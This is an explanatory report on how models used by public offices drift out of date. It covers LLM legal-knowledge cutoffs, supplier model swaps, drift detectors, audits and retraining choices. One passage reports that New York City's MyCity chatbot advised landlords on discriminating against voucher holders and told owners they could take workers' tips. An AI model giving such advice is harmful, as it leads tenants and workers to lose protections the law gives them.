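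Nicolaysen is cautious about the general effect. Across five models, the share of outdated answers was 17.8 percentage points higher for rules that changed after the cutoff. But those rules had also changed more often, so a random guess was more likely to match some old figure. When Nicolaysen counted only the most recent old figure, the difference fell to 3.9 points, which could be due to chance.

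Some facts go out of date without a new law. *Right Number, Wrong State?* (Feng, 2026) tested whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could give the income limits for Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people with low incomes, in all 50 states and the District of Columbia. The models had no documents to consult and did little or no reasoning before answering. They were right in 48% to 68% of answers about pregnant women and infants, but in only 21% and 28% of answers about parents. For parents, 12 of Claude's 51 figures and 13 of GPT's were consistently from an earlier year. Some states set this limit in dollars, so it changes every year as a percentage of the federal poverty level even if the state does nothing.

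It can be hard to tell whether an answer is outdated or wrong for another reason. Claude gave 41% of the poverty level as Oklahoma's limit for parents. Feng (2026) points out in *GT-FENG* that this figure matches two earlier Oklahoma limits and also Iowa's current one. An office that blamed the model's training cutoff might buy a newer model even if the old one had confused Oklahoma with Iowa.

A model trained after a legal change can still apply the old law. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on ten cases about an Indian law amended in 2018 and related court decisions. The model got seven right, compared with all 20 questions on two long-settled topics, though ten cases is a very small sample. One plausible reason for the lower score is that the training data contain decades of writing about the old rule.

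### What changes when models get documents

Prior and colleagues repeated the 115 questions twice, once with web search and once with a collection of German statutes. In the statute test, the software read the date in the question and searched only the provisions in force on that date. The table shows the share of answers that reached a fully correct conclusion and the share that fully applied the right version of the law.

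| What the model could use | ChatGPT-5.1: conclusion | ChatGPT-5.1: version | Claude Sonnet 3.7: conclusion | Claude Sonnet 3.7: version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory only | 40% | 14% | 24% | 5% |
| Web search | 47% | 17% | 63% | 56% |
| Statutes filtered by date | 83% | 75% | 87% | 70% |

Web search hardly helped ChatGPT-5.1, and the model's answers again never indicated that it lacked information. Searching was optional for the models, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT-5.1 didn't search, found old pages, or found the new rule but didn't use it.

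Cymbler, Guez and Fabre (2026), in *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG*, give better evidence on the last possibility. They asked eleven models 209 questions about French tax law as it stood on past dates. The models scored an average of 3.0% from memory, 2.7% when given only the current tax code, and 98.3% when software retrieved the version for the right date. The first two scores are low by design, because the team dropped any question that a model had answered from memory and nearly all those whose answer was still in the current code. The third is more informative because it shows that the models almost always used the right answer when given it, even on questions chosen because no model had answered them from memory.

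For a single rate or threshold, giving the model the right page seems to solve most of the problem. It is harder when the documents disagree. In *Question Answering under Temporal Conflict* (2025), models performed poorly with collections that mixed old and new facts, and sometimes did worse than with no documents. A ministry's website is such a collection if it keeps last year's guidance alongside this year's.

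Akarajaradwong and colleagues had 13 freely downloadable models apply the law to old Thai court cases, first using the law in force at the time and then using today's text. Using today's text lowered the average score by 0.45 points out of 10 on cases where the rule itself had changed, but made no difference where only the wording had changed. The models cited nearly the same sections in both tests, so an office that only checked whether answers cited the right section would have missed most of the decline.

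They also ranked 33 current models on 500 such cases. Claude Fable 5.1 came first, scoring 7.78 out of 10 when it could search the law and 7.40 from memory. Four small models never used the search tool at all. An office running one of those would get answers entirely from memory, even with a search system and an up-to-date collection of laws. Fable's high score from memory is for cases already decided, so it doesn't show how the model would do on a law passed next year.

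The tests go out of date too. The same team built an earlier test on Thai law as of 2024, and within two years 2.3% of the legal citations in its answer key no longer matched the current text. A government that kept using an old test would mark some correct answers wrong and give models credit for answers based on repealed rules.

### When the supplier changes the model

An office can also get different answers when the law stays the same, if the supplier replaces or adjusts the model. In the best-known study, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of GPT-4. Suppliers said little about such changes at the time.

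The first version of the paper caused alarm. According to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March and 2.4% in June. But every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have scored 100%. AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* reports a second test, on 500 numbers that were not prime, and concludes that the March version mostly guessed "prime", the June version mostly guessed "not prime", and neither could really tell whether a number was prime.

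Chen and colleagues later added 500 non-primes of their own, and accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The June version called almost every number non-prime, which is the right answer for half of the test. The March score suggests that the earlier version did more than guess, but these non-primes were easier than the critics', which excluded numbers with a factor below 30. About 95% of the non-primes in that range have such a factor.

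The paper's coding result drew a similar objection. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version was worse at following the instruction to return only code and added formatting marks around it. When the extra text was removed from both versions' answers, the share that passed was 52% for the earlier version and 70% for the June version, so the model had become better at programming.

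For an office, the change in format could matter more than the change in skill. In another test, GPT-4 had to answer yes or no in square brackets. It complied 99.5% of the time in March but only 0.5% in June, when it kept capitalising the first letter. Benefits software that looked for "[yes]" and treated anything else as a no would then reject nearly every applicant.

A small change in average accuracy can also hide a larger change in individual answers. On a medical licensing exam, GPT-4's score fell only from 86.6% to 82.4%, but 12.2% of its answers were different. Two claimants with identical circumstances could get opposite answers a few months apart, even if the law hadn't changed.

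Suppliers let customers lock a model version, within limits. In 2023 OpenAI kept its fixed versions available for only a few months, according to AI as Normal Technology. Some model names in Nicolaysen's test include a date that identifies the exact version, such as claude-haiku-4-5-20251001. But Nicolaysen had to drop two older Gemini models because Google no longer offered them to new users. An office that locks a version avoids sudden changes in behaviour, but it also locks the model's knowledge cutoff, so the model's knowledge gets older.

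Suppliers now publish some changes in dated release notes. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes* (2026) list a new model, GPT-6.1 Terra, under 26 October. UiPath told American public-sector customers on 29 April, in its *Autopilot release notes* (2026), that the default model in its office assistant had changed from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-4o. An office can use such notes to decide when to test again, but not to predict which of its own answers will change.

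Changing suppliers can give a chatbot an earlier training cutoff. In early 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the State Department switched its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* (2026) reports that the switch moved the end of the chatbot's training data from June 2025 to May 2024. In March 2026, its newest training data therefore went from nine months old to 22 months old. The department wrote in a memo, quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *US state department switches to OpenAI, phasing out Anthropic* (2026), that StateChat would use GPT-4.1 "for now".

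### Two public chatbots

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in 2023 to help businesses deal with the city's rules. When journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested it, it advised landlords on how to discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers and told business owners that they could take a share of their workers' tips, according to VICE's *Zohran Mamdani discontinues NYC's troubled chatbot*. The errors were present within months of the launch, so drift probably didn't cause them. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI chatbot still active* (2024) found that the city had left the chatbot online after the errors became public.

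Anyone who knew the law could type in a question and check the chatbot's answer, whereas a defendant cannot check a secret risk score. It still took almost two years and a new mayor to end the project. Zohran Mamdani, who took office in January 2026 and faced a large budget gap, called the chatbot "functionally unusable", according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026). As of 30 January, the city had no date for taking it down, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), but VICE describes it as gone.

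The British government tested its chatbot for longer before releasing it. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two public pilots over 18 months, in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions. Staff measured accuracy, reliability, speed, safety and trust. The chatbot went live in the GOV.UK app in May 2026 as an alternative to searching the government's guidance, which Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026) puts at 80,000 pages. The chatbot uses an Anthropic model, and a minister told Parliament in March that its answers come only from guidance on GOV.UK, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

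According to the Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), software monitors the live service and flags possible safety and quality problems for a person to review, and staff read conversation logs and failed answers. There seems to be no published outside test of the chatbot's errors. Because it draws only on official guidance, an old training cutoff should not make its answers outdated, as long as the model follows the guidance. But if the guidance itself is out of date, a wrong answer would still pass a check against it. A lawyer could catch the error by comparing a random sample of answers with the law itself.

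In January 2026 Anthropic announced that the British government had chosen it to help build and pilot another GOV.UK assistant, which would give people tailored advice, starting with finding work and training. Tailored advice is harder to check, because the full answer may not appear on any single page. If such an assistant also became an agent that could fill in and submit claims, an outdated rule could lead it to leave out a benefit the person was entitled to. The office would receive a valid form, with nothing on it to show that the person had asked for the missing benefit.

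## Warning signs visible before outcomes are known

A court has to wait two years to check a prediction of re-arrest, and a benefits office may never hear about the claims its software failed to make. But on the day of a decision, both can see who is applying, what scores the model gives, how often staff overrule it, whether a second model gives similar results, and the confidence level of the first model's predictions. These signals are quick and cheap to collect, but each detects only some changes in society.

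### The population stability index

The most common way to monitor a model's inputs is the population stability index, or PSI, which banks use for credit scoring. The office sorts its cases into bands, such as age groups or types of job. It then compares each band's share of the old data, e, with its share now, a:

PSI = Σ(aᵢ − eᵢ) · ln(aᵢ/eᵢ)

The index is zero if no share has changed, and any rise or fall adds to it. Suppose 50% of an unemployment office's claimants used to come from services, 30% from manufacturing and 20% from construction, and the shares are now 40%, 30% and 30%. Then

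PSI = (−0.1) · ln(0.8) + 0 + 0.1 · ln(1.5) = 0.022 + 0.041 = 0.063

By custom, a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) attributes these bands to Lewis, who wrote an early textbook on credit scoring. At 0.063, the office would do nothing, although construction's share of claimants has risen by half. That may be the right decision, because a good model still scores construction workers accurately if their prospects haven't changed. But the index would be the same if their prospects had collapsed.

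The customary cutoffs have no statistical basis, as Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, explains. Chance differences between two samples also raise the index, and by how much depends on the number of cases and bands. If nothing has changed, and n and m are the numbers of old and new cases, then

PSI · nm/(n + m)

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution, a standard yardstick for chance differences. With three bands, it exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time. A PSI of 0.063 passes that mark once the office has about 190 cases from each period. With ten bands and only 50 new cases, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 0.18.

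The result also depends on how the office draws the bands. If it had grouped services and construction together, the shares would have been 70% and 30% in both periods and the PSI would have been zero. If a band was empty in the old data, perhaps because a type of job is new, the PSI is infinite. Ba recommends the Jensen–Shannon divergence for small categories. It compares each period with the average of the two, so it stays finite even when a band is empty in one period.

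### Two-sample tests

A two-sample test compares old records with new ones and estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test does this for one numerical characteristic, such as age. It compares the share of people below each age in the two periods and finds the largest gap. Another kind of test trains a model to tell old records from new ones. If the model does better than guessing, the records have changed.

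These tests become extremely sensitive when an office has a lot of data. With n records from each period, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test signals a change at the usual 5% level if the largest gap exceeds about

1.36 · √(2/n)

The smallest change that triggers the alarm is 13.6 percentage points with 200 records and 0.19 points with a million. A tax authority with a million returns a year would get an alarm if the share of taxpayers under 35 rose from 40% to 40.2%. The alarm would be correct, but nobody would need to act on it. A large office should first decide how big a change would matter and set its alarm at that level.

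Running many tests causes false alarms too. An office that tests 22 characteristics at the 5% level has a 68% chance of at least one false alarm each time it runs them, if the tests are independent. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, but it makes real changes harder to detect.

Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, counted false alarms over 30 simulated days in which nothing had changed, using a standard income dataset with 14 characteristics per person. With 50 records a day, an alarm set at 0.2 on the population stability index (PSI) went off on all 30 days. It went off on about 12 days with 150 records a day and on fewer than two with 200. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test gave a false alarm on less than one day in 30, whatever the number of records.

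Singh then gradually raised the ages in the records by up to 20 years to see which tests would miss the change. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test detected it on up to 90% of days, and a model trained to tell old records from new detected it on up to 46%. Maximum mean discrepancy, a test that compares all the characteristics at once, detected almost nothing with its default settings.

The false-alarm figures for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test look too low. Even one test a day at the 5% level should average 1.5 false alarms in 30 days. Singh also reports that the Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but the paper's detailed tables show the same counts with and without it. The finding that PSI is unreliable in small samples is better supported because it agrees with the theory.

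### Real failures with normal inputs

Input monitors can't detect a pure relationship shift, because the inputs stay the same. For example, a lockdown can cut incomes without changing the roofs that a poverty model uses to estimate them. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay, 2026) demonstrates the problem with a model that predicted who would seek treatment in an artificial population based on a survey of mental health in the technology industry. The researchers gradually weakened the link between seeking treatment and how much a person's condition interfered with work, and left the other characteristics alone. Precision fell from 78% to below 70%, and none of the input monitors gave a reliable warning.

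The simulation's design made that result inevitable. The false alarms are more informative. One monitor, which tracked the largest change among 22 characteristics, first went off when the link had weakened by only 5% and precision was still 78%. It then went off at most of the later steps, but with no relation to how far the link had weakened. Staff who investigated the first few alarms would have found nothing wrong with the data and might have stopped looking.

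Input monitors also react to harmless changes. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) warns that tests of single characteristics do not measure how well the model performs, so they can lead an office to retrain a model that is working well.

### Scores and flag rates

An office can avoid some of these harmless alarms by monitoring the model's scores, which barely move when a characteristic with little weight changes. The simplest version is to track the share of cases the model flags. The hypothetical tax model, which flags 60% of faulty returns and 10% of correct ones, flagged 15% of all returns before the office sent out its checklist and 12.5% afterwards. The flag rate f depends on the base rate b:

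f = TPR·b + FPR·(1 − b)

Rearranging this gives

b = (f − FPR) / (TPR − FPR) = (12.5% − 10%) / (60% − 10%) = 5%

The office has learned that errors have halved without inspecting any new returns. *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018) extends this method to any number of possible outcomes. The method doesn't work if the model flags faulty and correct returns at the same rate, because the formula then divides by zero.

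The method assumes that faulty and correct returns each look the same as before, but the office can't confirm this from the returns alone. The same flag rate could also occur if people filed fewer suspicious-looking returns, while flagged and unflagged returns each remained as likely to be faulty as before. In that case, the base rate would be 9.1% and the precision 40%, instead of 5% and 24%.

The flag rate is also useless if the office always flags the same share of cases, as several VA programmes do by flagging veterans whose CAN scores rank in the top tenth. It is informative only if the threshold is fixed, as with the sepsis alerts.

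In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) monitored the scores of a model that predicts death in hospital within two weeks. They used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. They detected no shift when they compared the pandemic period as a whole with earlier data, but when they looked at 14 days at a time, they found one in April 2020, during the first wave and lockdown.

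Averaging over a long period can hide a short shock. If a flag rate jumps from 10% to 16% for two weeks, the six-month average is only about 10.5%. A shorter window makes the jump visible, but it contains fewer cases, so the rate varies more by chance.

The Toronto monitor also detected changes unrelated to a crisis. At one hospital, the numbers of two kinds of blood test changed, and the model's AUC for patients with respiratory disease fell by 0.12. When two other hospitals upgraded a third kind of blood test, the monitor found no shift.

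### When staff overrule the software

Staff overrides can reveal that the relationship between a model's inputs and outcomes has changed, even when the inputs haven't. This is possible because caseworkers know things that aren't in the file. If local hotels start hiring again, for example, job centre staff may begin to overrule high risk scores for cleaners months before any outcome data arrive.

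*A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) reviewed about 1,500 pop-up alerts at Mayo Clinic hospitals in the first half of 2023. One alert told staff that a patient was not under the right isolation precautions for an infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April, around the time the hospitals stopped requiring everyone to wear masks.

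Technical staff found no errors in the alert's logic and no changes to its software. A panel of more than thirty specialists was unfamiliar with the alert. Managers could see on their dashboards that overrides had risen, but not why. The team identified the change in masking policy as one of several causes only after interviewing people at the site with the most overrides.

An override rate is hard to interpret when staff already ignore most alerts. At Mayo, staff overrode about 95% of the alerts that accounted for the most overrides and 75% of the others. A rate of 95% can rise by only five points, however bad the alert becomes. A low rate is also ambiguous, because staff may agree with the software or may have stopped checking it.

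In a state that has replaced its caseworkers with AI, the override rate would be zero, which could look like perfect agreement on a dashboard. The state could have a second AI system review the first, but it could account for the hotels only if it had information from outside the file.

### Disagreement between models

Models trained on the same records tend to disagree more about unfamiliar cases than familiar ones. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* uses this to build an alarm called D3M. D3M generates many slightly different versions of a model's final step and finds the one that disagrees most often with the main model. It repeats this on many samples of old data to measure how much disagreement is normal. Once the model is in use, D3M raises an alarm if disagreement is higher than in 90% of those samples, so it should give a false alarm about 10% of the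 time when nothing has changed.

The researchers compared D3M with seven other methods in three situations where a model was known to have become less accurate. The table shows how often some of the methods detected the drop in accuracy from only 50 new cases.

| Method | Heart disease records | Everyday photographs | Tissue slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement (D3M) | 69% | 74% | 99% |
| Disagreement (Detectron, an earlier method) | 82% | 83% | 96% |
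| Change in the model's scores | 46% | 12% | 87% |
| Model trained to tell old data from new | 98% | 4% | 59% |
| Maximum mean discrepancy, improved version | 27% | 5% | 69% |

The two disagreement methods were the most consistent. The method that did best on heart disease records detected almost nothing in the photographs. With only ten cases, D3M's detection rates fell to 38%, 40% and 89%, and its results on the heart disease records varied widely from run to run.

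D3M also raised few false alarms when a change was harmless. The team trained a model on data from before 2018 to predict hospital deaths, then ran it on later patients. The model's performance barely fell, and D3M rarely raised an alarm.

A serious weakness of these methods is that all the versions learn from the same old records. If new records look like the old ones but now imply something different, every version can give the same outdated answer, and the monitor will show no problem. The guarantees for these methods hold only under assumptions that rule this out. Government agencies that check one supplier's model against another's should ask whether both suppliers used the same data.

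### The model's own stated uncertainty

Many models also give a confidence score with each answer. One way to use these scores is conformal prediction, in which the model gives a set of possible answers instead of one. Developers use recent cases with known outcomes to decide how large the sets must be to contain the right answer, say, 90% of the time. The share of sets that contain the right answer is called coverage. In principle, an office could treat larger sets as a sign that its model is performing poorly.

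In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, Lee (2026) tested conformal prediction on eight supply-chain tasks during COVID-19. Lee trained the models on data from before February 2020, set the size of the answer sets using data from February to July, and tested them on later data. Coverage fell from 90.8% to 13.7% in the worst task and stayed at 99.9% in the best.

In the tasks where the models failed badly, their prediction sets became smaller. The models were more confident than before but almost always wrong, so an office that monitored set size would have thought the models were improving.

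PSI and two other tests detected a shift in all eight tasks, but the strength of the signal was almost unrelated to the damage (the rank correlation was at most 0.19, where 1 would be a perfect match). Lee used a PSI threshold of 0.002, a fiftieth of the usual one, and counted anything above it as a shift.

A model's reliance on its single most important characteristic was a better guide, and developers can measure it before release. Its rank correlation with the loss of coverage was 0.83 in the eight tasks and 0.85 across 16 tasks in nine fields. However, one of the five models whose reliance exceeded Lee's suggested limit lost almost no coverage.

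In at least two of the three worst tasks, the most important characteristic was a document number. New documents have new numbers, so a model that relies on these numbers is likely to fail even without a pandemic. These failures were partly design errors, but they still show that a model can become more confident when given data unlike any it was trained on.

### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

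Some methods try to estimate a model's current accuracy directly. The simplest is to average its confidence. If a well-calibrated model is 88% confident in its answers on average, about 88% of them should be right.

Performance estimates based on a neural network's confidence tend to be too high because networks are usually overconfident. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, correct the confidence separately for each possible answer, because networks tend to be overconfident about common answers and underconfident about rare ones. In tests across 6,572 settings, their method reduced the estimation error by 43% in real-world classification tasks. They mainly studied changes in how images were taken, such as a hospital using a different scanner. The method assumes that a correction calculated from old data still holds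 for new data.

*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating a model's accuracy on new cases from the share in which its confidence exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model was right in 90% of old cases and had confidence above 0.7 in the same share. The threshold is then 0.7. If the model's confidence is above 0.7 in only 82% of new cases, the method estimates that its accuracy is now 82%. On image and text benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. They depend on the share of cases above the threshold still matching the model's accuracy.

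Another method is to reweight the old results. Suppose a tax model is right about 95% of employees and 80% of self-employed people, and the self-employed share of taxpayers rises from 20% to 50%. The model's overall accuracy should fall from 92% to 87.5%. Reweighting by group in this way works for an input shift if the old data include every kind of person and P(y|x) has not changed. For a base-rate shift, the office reweights by outcome, which requires P(x|y) to stay the same. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) allows for both shifts at once but assumes that only a few characteristics have changed.

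Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to predict where the first will make large errors, and raise an alarm if the share of cases with a high predicted error increases. In their tests, the second model predicted the size of errors poorly but still found between 40% and 90% of the large ones. To control false alarms, they assume that the share of cases wrongly marked as large errors does not rise after release. They found only small violations of this assumption in realistic tests.

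An office can also set in advance how much accuracy it is willing to lose. *Suitability Filter* (2025) tests whether estimated accuracy has fallen by more than a chosen margin, which avoids alarms about trivial changes.

### Why no method can always work

All of these methods must assume that something in particular has stayed the same. To see why, suppose taxpayers in two worlds file the same 10,000 returns, and the tax model flags the same 1,500 in both. In World A, the rules have not changed. In World B, a court has ruled that a deduction the model treats as suspicious is legal, and another ruling has made a common, ordinary-looking deduction invalid.

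| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged returns with an error | 600 of 1,500 | 200 of 1,500 |
| Other returns with an error | 400 of 8,500 | 800 of 8,500 |
| Precision | 40% | 13% |
| Accuracy | 87% | 79% |

A method that doesn't use outcomes can use only the old data, the model and the new returns. These are identical in the two worlds, so the method must give the same estimate of accuracy in both. True accuracy differs by eight points between them, so the estimate is wrong by at least four points in one. Better software or more returns would not help. Knowing the base rate would not help either, because 1,000 returns contain errors in both worlds.

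Garg and colleagues proved more generally that, without assumptions about the model, an office can work out the model's accuracy on new cases only if it knows enough about the shift to determine the new P(y|x), the relationship the model is supposed to estimate. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about sets of possible answers. Unless something restricts how P(y|x) can change, no method that lacks data on new outcomes can guarantee sets that are both useful and reliable for every type of outcome.

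Combining several signals doesn't solve this problem if they all come from the same tax returns. Inspectors' overrides of the model can reflect other information, since an inspector may have read about the court rulings.

### Which signals respond to which shifts

The table shows each shift occurring alone. An input monitor may still raise an alert during a relationship shift if the mix of people has also changed. The base-rate column assumes that cases with the outcome and cases without it each look the same as before.

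| Signal | Input shift | Base-rate shift | Relationship shift with unchanged inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI and two-sample tests | Yes, including harmless shifts | Often, but sometimes weakly | No |
| Scores, or flag rate with a fixed threshold | Yes, if the characteristics that changed affect the score | Yes | No |
| Flag rate when the office always flags the same share | No | No | No |
| Staff overrides | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, if staff know something the file leaves out |
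| Disagreement between models trained on the same data | Yes, if the new cases are unfamiliar | Sometimes | No |
| The model's stated uncertainty | Sometimes, but it can fall when it should rise | Sometimes | No |
| Accuracy estimates without outcomes | Yes, if the method assumes this shift | Yes, if the method assumes this shift | No |

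## Checking decisions against outcomes, and acting on the result

A tax office that can't tell World A from World B by studying its returns can find out by inspecting some of them. If inspectors check 30 of the 1,500 flagged returns, they should find errors in about 12 in World A and about four in World B. The office could then tell the two worlds apart about nine times in ten. It must choose the 30 at random, because returns that taxpayers complained about, or that an inspector found interesting, may not resemble the rest.

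The office also needs to check some of the 8,500 returns that the model did not flag, because they contain twice as many errors in World B as in World A. A random audit is a full check of cases drawn by chance from both groups.

### How many cases to check

By convention, statisticians accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing a real change, which they call 5% significance and 80% power. If an office knows the normal rate, p₀, and wants to notice a change to p₁, the number of cases it needs is about

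n = (1.96·√(p₀(1−p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1−p₁)))² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The table applies this to the veterans' score. In 2016, about 2.16% of the veterans the score did not flag went into hospital or died within 90 days.

| Change to notice | Normal rate | New rate | Cases to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in precision | 18.3% | 14.3% | 700 flagged |
| Half as large a fall in precision | 18.3% | 16.3% | 2,900 flagged |
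| Rise in missed cases | 2.16% | 3% | 2,600 unflagged |

Detecting a change half as large requires checking roughly four times as many cases, so an office should decide how much damage it can tolerate before choosing how many to check. It also needs a good record of how the model performed at launch. If the VA had to estimate the model's precision at launch from a sample too, it would need about 1,340 flagged cases from each period, instead of 700 from the later period alone.

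If precision stayed at 18.3%, the seemingly small rise in missed cases would mean the model now catches 40% of cases instead of 48%. Among 5.6 million veterans, about 42,000 more would go into hospital or die without having been on the list. An office that audited only flagged cases would miss this change, because precision would be the same as before.

The VA already has its own hospitals' records for every veteran, so it can check admissions there without sampling. An audit would be more useful for finding admissions that those records may leave out. Staff could phone 700 flagged veterans and ask whether they had been admitted to a community hospital, which would show how many of the apparent false positives really were false.

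A clean audit can be falsely reassuring when errors are rare. If inspectors check 300 unflagged cases and find nothing wrong, the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Inspectors should also work without seeing the model's score, or they may defer to it.

### Surveys and lotteries

A household survey can measure outcomes that no office records, such as whether aid is reaching poor families. For this, interviewers have to record both what a family spends and whether it receives the payment. The state has to repeat the survey with the same questions, because a change in the questions can look like a change in society. People who have moved or who fear officials are less likely to take part, even if the benefits office never sees the answers, and they may be the people the model gets wrong.

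The state has to make some decisions at random to learn what a jailed defendant would have done if released, or how a claimant would have fared on a course the job centre never offered, because neither an audit nor a survey can show this.

In the town where the pessimistic model predicts that 30% of claimants will find work, the job centre could offer the course to 25 claimants chosen at random. If the course raises the true rate to 60%, about 15 of them would find jobs instead of seven or eight, and a test of this size would detect the difference more than four times in five.

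A court could do the same with the 200 defendants whom its tool gives a 50% risk. If it released 25 of them at random and the true risk was 20%, police would re-arrest about five, compared with 12 or 13 if the tool was right. The calculation is as simple as the job centre's, but the crimes behind those five arrests may have victims. The other 175 defendants would stay in jail even though the court had no reason to think them more dangerous than the 25 it released. A court would probably need a statute to do this, and it should limit the random draw to people close to the cutoff, where the case for jail is weakest.

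Lotteries are easiest to defend when a programme has fewer places than eligible people, because some people will miss out anyway. They are indefensible for urgent treatment or for benefits that everyone who qualifies is legally entitled to receive.

### Checking continuously

An office that runs a fresh test at the 5% level every month has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if nothing has changed. If it tests only in December to avoid this, a failure that begins in January can continue all year.

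Sequential tests let an office look at the results as often as it likes. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, describe one that works like a series of bets. The office starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets on each case that the error rate has risen above ε, the highest rate it is willing to tolerate. Let z be 1 if the case turns out to be an error and 0 if not, and let λ be the size of the bet. After t cases, the stake is

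M = (1 + λ(z₁ − ε)) · (1 + λ(z₂ − ε)) · … · (1 + λ(zₜ − ε))

If the error rate never rises above ε, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. The office therefore raises the alarm when the stake reaches 20.

For the veterans' score, an error could be a flagged veteran who doesn't have the outcome, with ε set at 81.7%, the error rate at the original precision. With a λ of 0.27, each false positive multiplies the stake by 1.049 and each correct flag multiplies it by 0.779. At the original precision, these gains and losses balance on average. If precision has fallen to 14.3%, the stake typically grows by about 0.6% per case and reaches 20 after roughly 530 cases.

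That figure is for a test that begins after precision has already fallen. While a model is working well, the stake tends to shrink. After 1,000 cases at normal precision, it would typically be about 0.002, and the office would then need around 1,600 more cases to notice the same fall. The office could start a new test every year, but each one would have its own 5% chance of a false alarm.

The test requires no assumption about which kind of shift has occurred, but errors must have a maximum size, and the office must set each bet before it sees the result. In the version that Timans and colleagues describe, the office also learns the outcome of each decision before it makes the next one, which few governments can do. For the veterans' score, the alarm would come at least 90 days late, and for a bail score, the test would cover only the defendants whom judges released. Timans and colleagues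 also warn that the limit on false alarms applies to each threshold separately, so an office that tests ten thresholds will get more false alarms.

### Recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

Recalibration is the quickest repair. It requires only enough recent outcomes to estimate how far off the stated risks are, and an audit of a few hundred cases may be enough for a rough correction. Retraining can correct the ranking of cases as well as the stated risks, but it usually takes thousands of recent cases, which don't exist yet just after an abrupt change. After a shock, it therefore makes sense to recalibrate from the first audit and retrain once enough new outcomes have arrived.

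Models vary in how long they can go without retraining. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, studied models that predict suicide attempts among mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. They trained models for each year from 2010 to 2020 and compared old and new ones on the same patients. They measured ageing as the older model's shortfall in AUC, as a share of the new model's margin above 0.5. A model trained on all the data available at the time fell short by 5.1% of that margin after two years and 12.1% after eight. If a new model had an AUC of 0.80, the two-year-old model would have an AUC of about 0.785 and the eight-year-old one about 0.764.

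One of the drops was larger than those averages. On patients from 2020, a model trained on data up to 2019 had an AUC of 0.888, while one trained on data up to 2015 had 0.824. American hospitals switched to new diagnosis codes in October 2015, which probably explains part of the difference. An office that retrained its model on a fixed schedule could have retrained it a month before the switch and gained very little.

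The researchers also tested their own method for making models last longer. It fits a separate model to each past period, then, from the mixtures of those models that still work reasonably well on recent patients, chooses the one with the best worst-case performance. The resulting model's ranking performance fell by 2.6% after two years and 7.7% after eight. As Xiong and colleagues acknowledge, the method assumes that future changes will resemble past ones, so it could fail in a new pandemic. The study measured only how well the models ranked patients, so the accuracy of the stated risks may have declined faster.

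*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared ways of maintaining a model that predicts loan defaults. It used 1.35 million loans and tested each approach on every year from 2010 to 2018. In the table, calibration error is the average gap between predicted risks and actual default rates, in percentage points.

| Policy | Average AUC | Average calibration error |
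|---|---|---|
| No updates | 0.608 | 3.5 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 2.6 |
| Retrain every year | 0.661 | 2.5 |
| Update after warning signs (one retraining, two recalibrations) | 0.641 | 3.2 |

Yearly recalibration improved the accuracy of the predicted risks almost as much as yearly retraining, but it did not improve the model's ranking of cases. Retraining once, after warning signs appeared, raised AUC about three-fifths as much as retraining nine times.

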